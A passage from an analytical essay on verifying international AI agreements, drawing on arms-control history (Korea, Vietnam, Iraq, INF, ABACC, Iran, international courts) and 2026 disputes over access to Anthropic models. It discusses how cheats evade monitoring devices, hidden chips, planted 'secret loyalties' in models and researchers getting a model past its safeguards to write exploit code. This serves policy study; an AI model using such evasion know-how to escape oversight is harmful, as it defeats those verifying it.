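A cheat will choose the least protected route. If verifiers catch 95% of false training logs but only 30% of hidden sites, the cheat will build a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught. This is why Baker and colleagues want several independent methods for each step, and why Koopmanschap and Barten think the scheme's success would depend on the search for hidden chips.

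### Equipment that both sides would trust

Much of this depends on devices that both governments trust. An American meter in a Chinese data centre might secretly transmit what it records, and a Chinese meter might report whatever Beijing wanted. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem, and one of their solutions was to let each side bring its own instruments.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration argued that distant seismic stations could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and wanted to measure them on site. In the American method, technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb, and instruments recorded how fast the shock wave moved as it crushed the cable. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that a larger explosion produces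 a faster initial shock wave, so technicians could estimate the yield from its speed.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The visitors used their own equipment, so they did not have to trust the host's figure. The governments later agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The experiment shows that bitter rivals can admit each other's instruments to very secret places. But technicians had to come with the instruments, and American and Soviet inspectors also visited in person under later missile treaties.

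An explosion is easier to measure than an AI model, because each side can record the same shock wave without opening the bomb. Checking a model is more like using an instrument to identify a nuclear warhead. The instrument's readings would reveal secrets about the warhead's design, so engineers have proposed sealing it in a box that shows only a green or red light. The owner may then worry that the box is storing the readings, and the inspector may worry that it always shows green. Britain and Norway designed such a box together, an approach that lets both sides study every part before the box is used. After decades of arms control, Washington and Moscow still have no chip design that both trust.

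For AI, Baker and colleagues also propose simple, openly published designs that both sides would examine and perhaps develop jointly. Each side could then take apart a random selection of the finished devices. If the verifying country delivers 20 meters, two of which contain hidden transmitters, and the host dismantles ten at random, the host has a 76% chance of getting at least one of the two. The host would still have to recognise the tampering, which can be difficult. Researchers have shown that a chip maker can plant a flaw during production without adding any circuits or changing the layout, so an ordinary inspection under a microscope would miss it.

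Other designs would avoid shared chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. A glass splitter, which has no electronics to corrupt, could send the same light signal to an American computer and a Chinese one. Each would hash the traffic on its own chips, and the two governments could compare the results. The host would have to check everything the foreign computer sent out to make sure it contained only hashes. The gateway is so far only a schematic design, and it would reveal little about work that never left the cluster.

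The most developed suggestion for repeating training runs is a small cluster that both countries guard. The verifier would supply and secure the chips so that it could trust the results. The host would control the outgoing connections and search people as they left, to keep its model weights inside. Each country would rely on its own people for the part it cared about most, though a bribed guard could still defeat the arrangement. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

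### Where loyalty returns

These devices would change which parts of verification national loyalty could compromise, but people would still have to design the chips, run the draw and interpret the results. The Chinese government would distrust an American engineer who certified an American chip, just as it would distrust an American inspector. It could send its own engineer to examine the design, but the chipmaker would then have to show a rival how the chip works.

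Analysts will often have to interpret the results as well. A small mismatch in a recomputed training run might come from rounding or from careful fraud, and unexplained power use might mean a secret computing job or an inefficient cooling system. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, each government would rely on its own analysts. An American analyst would be unlikely to overlook Chinese cheating, though she might exaggerate it if her government wanted an excuse to leave the agreement. Smaller countries without their own satellites and chip experts would have to choose which great power to believe.

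Politics would also affect how an international body handled the evidence it received. In the MIRI draft, the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the 15 council seats, and that council could vote against an inspection. Inspectors would need the approval of both the country being inspected and the country that requested the visit. A scheme designed to avoid relying on people would still leave some of its most important decisions to national representatives.

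Verification between rivals also covers only the rules they have agreed on. A limit on training would not restrict how the president used a permitted model in his offices, and if Chinese intelligence caught him misusing it, Beijing would have no treaty violation to report. The two governments could agree to log how their officials use AI and let each other check a sample of the logs. But each leader would then have to give a rival evidence about how he governs, and a leader who planned to abuse the technology would have the most reason to refuse.

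## How overseers sent by governments have behaved

Since the 1950s, governments have sent people to watch other countries' armies, missile factories and uranium stocks. In some cases, the overseers' loyalty to their own side made supervision almost worthless within months, while in others, inspectors who openly worked for one side did their job for more than a decade. The difference had more to do with the questions inspectors had to answer and how many colleagues had to agree with them than with the inspectors' character.

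### Two votes against two in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, drawn equally from two hostile camps, and its record helps show whether rivalry keeps overseers honest. The commission had to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons, though both could rotate up to 35,000 soldiers a month and replace worn-out equipment piece for piece. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson, 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). "Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. Ten teams, each with officers from both camps, watched five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Ten mobile teams waited to investigate complaints elsewhere.

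Each of the four members had one vote, and nobody could break a tie, so two members could stop an investigation. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, gave examples in a written answer to Parliament in May 1954, printed in Hansard as *UN Commission North Korea Obstruction*. The UN Command asked the commission four times that winter to look for South Korean prisoners whom the Communists had allegedly forced into their armies, and the Polish and Czechoslovak members blocked every request. Lloyd's government had fought on the UN side, but records from the Communist side support his account of how the two members behaved.

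Inspectors in the North could see very little, because they had to give two hours' notice and could not examine original documents. At the Manpo railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the cargo always matched the North Korean declaration. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, toured a station at Sinuiju in November 1953 with about 30 people and found boxes of apples. By the end of February 1954, according to Lloyd, the UN Command had reported bringing in 2,434 combat aircraft and 8,189 weapons, mostly as replacements. The Communist side had reported no aircraft and one weapon, although Chinese forces in Korea were at least as large as those of the UN.

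The commission did inspect the airfield at Uiju, where the UN Command believed that the North had brought in fighter planes in crates. According to Czech foreign ministry records described by Smetánka in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace*, a Chinese officer told the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates on 12 October 1953, the day the request arrived, to argue that no inspection was necessary and to gain time without obviously delaying. The team reached Uiju two days later and eventually saw many new combat aircraft. The North Koreans said the planes had been there since the war but would not produce the flight logs that could have proved it. The Czechoslovak members wanted the commission to endorse this explanation, Sweden and Switzerland refused, and the commission issued no report. At the next private meeting, a Czechoslovak delegate complained to the Chinese that they had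 wasted more than 46 hours in which they could have emptied the airfield.

Smetánka estimates that about 100 of these secret meetings took place in the commission's first year, or two a week. A Chinese officer usually told the delegates what line to take in the next day's session. Nobody had needed to corrupt the delegates, because Czechoslovakia had joined mainly to help protect North Korean and Chinese interests, according to Tomek, another historian in the same volume.

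Rivalry led to accusations, and the Swedes and Swiss pressed for investigations, but the commission could not reach a finding because it needed three votes and two members always refused. In the earlier illustration, an overseer speaks up about a breach 70% of the time. At that rate, if the two willing members could each have published a report alone, at least one would have done so in 91% of cases, compared with none under the commission's voting rule.

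Sweden and Switzerland behaved differently from Poland and Czechoslovakia. When Poland and Czechoslovakia asked for inspections in the South that went beyond the armistice terms, Sweden and Switzerland at first agreed, but they could not get similar inspections in the North. They also resisted the side that had nominated them. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* contains an American plan to persuade them to leave the commission or shrink their teams, which would have given the UN Command grounds to remove Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors from South Korean ports. In 1956 they still refused to withdraw unless both sides agreed, according to the US Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956). Both governments wanted to avoid trouble with China and the Soviet Union, so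 self-interest helped them stay independent of Washington. Even so, Dodis (2023), the research centre that publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents, describes the two countries as neutral representatives of the southern side.

Grafström found the UN Command's reports on weapons careless, and from April 1954 the Command restricted inspectors in the South much as the North did. On 31 May 1956 it suspended the inspections, citing the North's violations, and a year later it stopped observing the ban on new weapons. The armistice required both sides to agree to such changes. The North's obstruction gave the United States a reason to abandon limits it already found inconvenient, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in early 1958.

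Only a threat to leave improved the Communist members' behaviour. In April 1954 Sweden and Switzerland warned that they might withdraw, and within a week the Chinese told their allies not to obstruct inspections. That August Premier Zhou Enlai called the generals to Beijing and told them to keep the commission busy and be friendlier to the Swedes and Swiss, so that the Americans would take the blame if it collapsed. All four members signed their first joint report the following month. An AI inspectorate whose members could resign publicly would have some of the same leverage over a host that cared about its reputation.

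North Korea misled even the overseers who were loyal to its side. Czechoslovak delegates complained in their reports that it gave them false information, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. In 1958 a mine badly wounded a Polish delegate in an illegal minefield that the North Koreans had poorly concealed. The delegates' loyalties also changed when their governments' loyalties did. After the Soviet Union and China fell out in the 1960s, the Czechoslovaks became more reluctant to pass on North Korean accusations, and Tomek finds their reports from that decade more credible. After communism ended in Europe, North Korea forced out the Czechs in 1993 and the Poles in 1995 because it no longer considered them neutral.

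### A chairman from outside the blocs in Vietnam

The Geneva agreements of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina, created a three-country supervisory commission for Vietnam. Canada came from the Western side and Poland from the Communist side, while India, which belonged to neither, chaired it. The commission's inspectors relied on the opposing armies for transport and access. It could settle many matters by majority vote, but decisions about violations that might restart the war had to be unanimous. Members who disagreed could file separate reports.

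India's vote allowed the commission to make findings against both sides. In June 1962 India and Canada reported, with Poland dissenting, that North Vietnam had sent men and arms into the South and that South Vietnam had accepted more American military aid than the agreements allowed. In February 1965 India and Poland drew attention to American air raids on the North, and Canada added a statement blaming the North's aggression for the crisis. The public learned more from these reports than from the Korean commission, but neither side changed course because the commission could not enforce anything.

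Members also used their posts for other government business. The Canadian commissioner Blair Seaborn carried American messages to Hanoi in 1964 and 1965, and his Polish counterpart Janusz Lewandowski helped arrange a secret attempt at peace talks in 1966. Both efforts might have shortened the war, and a channel between enemies can be more useful than another inspection report. But a host that sees an overseer acting as a diplomat has less reason to believe she is only there to inspect.

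The Paris agreement of January 1973 returned to a commission of four members, with Canada and Indonesia from the non-communist side and Hungary and Poland from the communist side, and required them to act unanimously. Canada, which had expected little after nearly 20 years on the earlier commission, left after six months. The fighting continued until North Vietnam won in 1975. Negotiators repeated the Korean arrangement two decades after it had failed, probably because neither side would have accepted a body that could rule against it. Governments that negotiate AI oversight will be tempted to do the same, because giving each side a veto causes no problems until somebody cheats.

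### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent most of the inspectors and kept paying them, but the commission's executive chairman decided what to inspect and reported directly to the Council. No government could block a finding through its own inspector. The inspectors had the legal right to go anywhere in Iraq, though Iraqi officials often delayed them or hid documents.

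UNSCOM was a success, judged by what it found. It supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Its inspectors also traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years. Experts from the United States, Britain and other countries hostile to Saddam Hussein did much of this work. They had good reason to search hard, as advocates of using representatives from rival nations would expect.

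In January 1999 American officials acknowledged using UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq, to gather intelligence on the Iraqi government. Barton Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that March that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications, reportedly without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, partly as an excuse for obstruction, and some of the equipment they relied on turned out to be used for spying. The inspectors had left Iraq before these disclosures, just ahead of American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return.

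In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission for Iraq, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none, with China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstaining. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees on UN pay, and Article 100 of the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from governments. Hans Blix, who led it, would accept intelligence from governments but would not give them inspection findings in return. Between November 2002 and March 2003 UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles of banned weapons, although it would not declare that none existed. After the invasion, a much larger American-led search concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks after the 1991 war. The international staff had been more careful with the evidence than the governments that wanted military action, which is the best support in this record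 for an independent civil service.

Putting inspectors on UN contracts gave Iraq one less reason to refuse entry and made it harder for a government to use them as its agents. UNMOVIC still depended on governments for tips about where to look, and an employee could still have kept a hidden loyalty, as the Soviet officials at the UN did. The inspectors also had no power over what governments did with their findings, and the United States and Britain went to war while Blix was asking for more months of inspections. Iraq had let the inspectors in only with an American invasion force gathering nearby, so its cooperation is weak evidence that UN contracts alone would have won its trust.

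The camera system is the most relevant example for data centres because the spying did not require any disloyal inspectors. UNMOVIC's staffing rules would not have prevented it, but randomly dismantling the equipment, as Baker and colleagues propose for AI monitoring devices, might have.

### Partisans at the factory gate

The American and Soviet inspectors who moved to towns with each other's missile plants in 1988 did not claim to be neutral. Their governments had signed the INF Treaty the year before, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To make sure that neither side secretly built more, each could keep up to 30 of its own officials outside one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, west of the Ural mountains, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

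The plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a first stage very similar to that of the banned SS-20. The inspectors measured vehicles leaving the plant and could X-ray any container big enough to hold a banned missile. They could not walk around the assembly hall, so they learned little about how the missiles worked.

An inspector's national loyalty could do little harm here. An American who overlooked a banned missile would have endangered her own country. If she had invented one, the Soviets could have produced measurements to disprove her claim and treated American trucks in Utah the same way. Each government drew its own conclusions and took complaints to the other, with no need to agree on a joint report, so a stubborn inspector could start an argument but not suppress a finding. The inspections lasted the full 13 years that the treaty allowed, and Americans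 stayed at Votkinsk until 2009 under a later treaty. The Joint Verification Experiment also relied on visitors who were openly loyal to their own side.

The INF Treaty's negotiators had picked a question that a tape measure could help to answer. The treaty broke down in 2019 over a different question, whether a new Russian missile could fly further than 500 kilometres. Russia showed foreign officials what it said was the missile's launch container. American officials did not attend, because a missile's range is not visible from the outside and the right to inspect had expired long before.

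Argentina and Brazil both ran secret nuclear programmes under military rule. In 1991 their civilian governments set up a shared inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country appoints two of the agency's four commissioners. Most inspectors keep their jobs at home and work for the agency when it calls them. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants to see whether the uranium and plutonium on site match the plant's accounts. They can weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with earlier records.

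The two countries in such a scheme could collude, each overlooking the other's missing uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reduces this risk because, under an agreement with both countries, it also inspects the plants and draws its own conclusions. The two governments would have to deceive it too.

Both cases probably make partisan inspection look better than it is. Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race. Countries that admit each other's inspectors usually have less to hide. But the Korean armistice also began with both sides' consent, and its inspections failed almost at once. The partisan inspectors looked for physical objects, had access that each side could withdraw if the other cheated, and could report without their rivals' permission. Korea's inspectors also had physical objects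 to count, but the host controlled what they saw and their colleagues what they could report.

### Iran and the power to refuse

IAEA inspectors are international civil servants, and in most countries their loyalty is rarely an issue. But a state can reject individual inspectors, which lets it weaken a team without refusing inspections altogether. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. The IAEA said they made up about a third of its most experienced group there. The agency objected but could not overrule the decision.

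A more serious break followed the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and the next month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. In September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for inspections, according to *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* (Ahmadova, 2025). By November 2025, inspectors were back at many of the sites that the strikes had not hit (IAEA, 2025). A new war began on 28 February 2026. In mid-November, Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities.

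Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the level needed for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that this could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, and it does not know where the material is now. In September 2026 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, still refused the agency access to the sites hit in the strikes until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He said the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

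At the board meeting that followed, governments divided much as they had in Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting had ended and Iran had convincing guarantees against new attacks. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an article by the openly pro-government Iranian news agency ABNA24, gives the government's reasoning, which is that the United States can see what inspectors find and might use it to choose targets.

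The agency produced no evidence for that claim, and a government that wanted to hide uranium would say the same thing. But a report on which tunnels had survived would be useful to an air force even if an honest inspector wrote it. Changing the inspector's employer or nationality would not solve this, because Iran would still need to trust everyone who read her report.

An AI inspectorate could face the same objection. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the inspectors' chip register could also serve as a target list if members resorted to bombing data centres. Fear of an attack would therefore be a plausible reason for a host government to keep inspectors out, and other governments could not tell whether the fear was real or an excuse to hide something.

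### Judges who rule on their own countries

Votes in international courts are better evidence of how often national loyalty changes an overseer's decisions than case studies, which cannot show frequency. Judges of many nationalities vote on the same case, so researchers can compare their votes. The International Court of Justice has 15 judges, elected by the UN's members for nine-year terms. A judge may hear a case to which her own country is a party, and a party with no judge of its own nationality on the court can appoint one for that case.

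*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) analysed the court's votes in disputes between states since 1946. Judges backed their own country about 90% of the time. Judges with no tie to either side would back a given party about half the time on average, because every vote for one side is a vote against the other. Posner and de Figueiredo also found that when judges' own countries were not involved, they tended to favour states about as wealthy as their own, and perhaps those with a similar political system. They found little or no sign that judges favoured military allies.

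The 90% figure does not necessarily mean that governments give instructions. A judge may share her country's view of the law because she trained there, and a government choosing a judge for one case can look for someone who already agrees with it. Whatever the reason, other governments can learn little from her support for her country. If a country deserves to win half of its cases, and its judge supports it every time it deserves to win and 80% of the time it doesn't, her support raises the chance that the country is right only from 50% to 56%. A vote against her country would show that it was wrong, because in this example she never opposes it when it is right.

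One biased judge has limited influence on a bench of 15. If the other 14 voted independently and were equally likely to vote either way, they would split evenly 21% of the time, and only then would her vote decide the case. If bias made her 40 percentage points more likely to vote for her country, it would raise the country's chance of winning by about 8 points (0.21 × 0.4). The effect is probably smaller, because real judges hear the same arguments and tend to agree more often than this, and a judge from the other side would offset much of it. In Korea, by contrast, two biased members of the four-member supervisory commission could always prevent a finding.

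The European Court of Human Rights is a more encouraging case. It hears complaints against governments, mostly from individuals, and the judge elected from the accused country always takes part, usually as one of seven. Erik Voeten studied when judges dissented in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) and found no evidence that they systematically favoured countries for cultural or geopolitical reasons. Judges from former communist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments. However, he found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own country. At the time, judges served six-year terms and could serve again only if their government renominated them. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term.

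Voeten's result supports the case for staff whose next job does not depend on a government. It may not carry over fully to AI, because a complaint about prison conditions embarrasses a government but rarely threatens its power. International Court of Justice disputes over things like borders or oil fields have stakes closer to those of a frontier model, and the judges in that court were strongly attached to their own countries.

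### Which AI tasks resemble which cases

Loyalty did the most harm when an overseer's government had a direct interest in the answer and she could stop others from giving a different one. It mattered less when anyone could check the answer with an instrument. The tasks of an AI oversight team fall at different points between Votkinsk and Uiju:

| Task | What overseers could disagree about | What an inspector could learn for her government | Closest precedent |
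|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at a declared site | A number | The site's size and layout | Votkinsk and Magna |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether a small mismatch matters | Little, if the data stay in a sealed room | ABACC's accounts |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | How much evidence is enough | The model's strengths and weaknesses | UNSCOM |
| Searching for a secret loyalty | Who planted something, and whether it was deliberate | Code, data and training methods | The aircraft at Uiju |
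| Judging how a leader uses a model | Whether lawful acts amount to a seizure of power | Secrets of state | The Vietnam commissions |

Openly partisan inspectors would do worst at the tasks near the bottom of the table, which matter most for preventing capture. At Uiju everyone could see the aircraft, but the host kept the flight logs that would have shown when they arrived. A team that found a suspicious pattern in a model would be in the same position if the developer withheld the training records. Countries could avoid part of this problem by agreeing in advance which records a host must hand over and treating a refusal as a breach in itself.

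Equal access would also be hard to arrange. The United States and China could exchange inspectors on the terms used at the missile plants, because each has frontier projects the other wants to see. Brazil and the Netherlands have no comparable projects, so if another country turned away their inspectors, they could not respond by turning away its inspectors. Even a joint project between great powers would have this weakness if all its data centres were in one country.

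The commission in MacAskill's plan would be made up of allies from one camp. That makes it more like Poland and Czechoslovakia supervising North Korea than Argentina and Brazil inspecting each other. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the Czechoslovak delegates took orders from their ally's army, whereas someone in The Hague would object if an American general briefed Dutch inspectors twice a week. Sweden and Switzerland resisted the United States when it wanted them to leave, but they were outside its alliances, unlike the founding countries in MacAskill's plan.

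The easiest protection to adopt is a rule that any member may publish its own findings without the others' consent. Vietnam's first commission had a similar rule, and the missile inspectors never needed such consent. The rule would not make a captured project safe, since both Vietnams ignored the reports about them. It would also make leaks and false accusations easier, so members would have to agree on what a report could reveal about the model. But a president who had won over three of five governments would still risk the other two publishing what they found.

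## What states let foreign overseers see

A right to publish is of little use to inspectors who have seen nothing. In Korea and Iraq, the host controlled much of what inspectors saw, and a government with a frontier AI project could do the same. Some governments keep inspectors out to hide cheating, but others fear that even an honest inspection would expose secrets an enemy could use, a concern Iran says it has.

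### Why proof and secrecy conflict

An arms race costs both sides money, and an agreement to stop would leave both better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that such agreements are rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Fear of cheating cannot be the full explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look anywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A deal is therefore possible only if inspections catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, without teaching the inspecting state so much that it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming.

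Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state may secretly build a weapon and the other watches. In slightly simplified notation, cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that one period of cheating produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if caught without it, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, which is the most the cheat can lose when the deal collapses. The discount factor δ is a little below one because states care less about later periods.

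Suppose that the territory or influence in dispute is worth 1 a year, and that δ is 0.9, so all future years together are worth 10. A conflict would leave the inspecting state with 6 and the host with 3, and destroy the remaining 1. With the new weapon, the host could get 8. A year of cheating costs 0.09 and has a 20% chance of success. Inspectors then have to detect cheating about nine times out of ten. The deal also fails if their discoveries raise what their own state could expect from a conflict from 6 to more than 6.1. Other invented numbers would give a wider margin, but these show how a small military advantage can prevent a deal that would spare both sides a war. If inspections gave no such advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the host could allow more inspection until cheating was almost certain to fail.

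Between the world wars, the great powers found battleships easier to limit than aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and other countries could count them through spies and newspapers, so the Washington and London naval treaties limited them without inspections. A factory making airliners could switch to bombers, so checking a limit on bombers would have meant sending inspectors inside. Britain resisted inspections, partly because its military stocks had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A country whose AI project had fallen behind would have a similar reason to keep out even its allies' inspectors.

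In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors who questioned its staff could learn how to reach him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved this office, his palaces or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had banned weapons, but he had none.

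The recordings are strong evidence for the theory in Iraq's case, but it is harder to test elsewhere because it depends on how dangerous leaders believe inspections to be, and they can change their minds without learning any new military facts. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided that it could not accept such visits itself. Soviet leaders dropped their own objections largely because they concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than valuable secrets. Gorbachev's wish for an agreement probably made that conclusion easier to reach. AI inspections will sometimes put real secrets at risk, but a government that does not want them can cite that risk in any case.

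### What an AI inspection would give away

Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the model, whereas a missile inspector may learn something about a missile but cannot leave with a working one. A description of how the developers trained the model could be nearly as valuable to a state with enough chips of its own.

A model's weights and its training method need different protection. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and guards let an inspector take out one megabyte of results a day. Taking out the weights would require a million days, or about 2,700 years, but the training method might fit on a single page that she could take out on the first day. The model's answers are also valuable because a competitor can train its own model to imitate them, so a host would want to limit how many questions she could ask.

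How much an inspection gives away also depends on what else is on the site. In Coe and Vaynman's account, inspections are safest at sites run by private firms with no defence role, where a free press already reports much of what happens, and most dangerous at military bases and offices that protect the regime. Companies do most frontier AI work today, so a government that moved it into a secret national project would make inspections harder to accept just when they were most needed.

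To check for capture, such as a president using the model against his opponents, overseers would need to read requests from his own office, including legitimate but highly sensitive ones about military plans, trade talks and foreign spies. An honest president might refuse as firmly as a dishonest one. If one leader in ten is planning to seize power, and all of these refuse along with four-fifths of the honest ones, a refusal raises the chance that a leader is plotting from 10% to only about 12%.

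Governments sometimes settle for inspecting the less sensitive part of a programme. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI agreement could similarly cover data centres and leave out government offices. Such an agreement might still limit an arms race, but it would do little to prevent capture.

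Another option is a rule so broad that outsiders can check it from a distance. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that spies would not have needed to tell military ones from civilian ones. Such a ban would have disrupted ordinary life far too much. MIRI's very low limit on training runs follows similar reasoning, and would also stop many harmless uses.

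### The American order of June 2026

A host country can quickly shut foreigners out, as the United States did when it restricted two models that the American company Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defended computer networks. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been one of the few organisations with access to both before release.

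At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. One member of the House of Lords complained that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The National Law Review called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

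The letter cited national security but gave no details. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, a claim that served its interests but that others could check because it named the models. Officials may also have worried that a group linked to China would use the technique to reach Mythos, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this explanation came only from anonymous sources.

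Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos. The company promised to report malicious activity to the government and to give it expanded early access to important new models.

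The order made no exception for overseers, though it was not aimed at them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it also covered people who defended computer networks in partner countries. A similar order would especially damage a joint project with a mixed oversight team. If a president excluded all foreigners, the only inspectors left would be those whose careers and clearances he controlled. He could justify this as a response to a real security flaw, and the foreign inspectors could not return to check his explanation.

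### How Britain lost access and regained it

The next restriction affected overseers directly. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first letting the British institute test it, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this the next day.

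The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a senior American official told Politico the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that Washington had handled all new frontier models this way. The last claim is hard to reconcile with British testing of Fable and Mythos before their release in June, unless American testers had already finished.

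The security argument is still plausible. Testing a model that is good at finding software flaws could reveal weaknesses in American networks to a foreign tester before anyone had repaired them. British testers were unlikely to attack those networks, since Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, but they could lose the information to someone who would. Coe and Vaynman wrote about adversaries, but an ally's inspection can also expose a weakness to a third country.

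The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying that the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders", according to Business Standard. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute. The institute acknowledged in a letter that it did not have Mythos 5.1, and said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States did.

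On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described a softer American attitude to international safety work. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it was unclear whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1, nearly six weeks after its launch. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

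Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the *Telegraph*, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked him whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

### What legal rights might change

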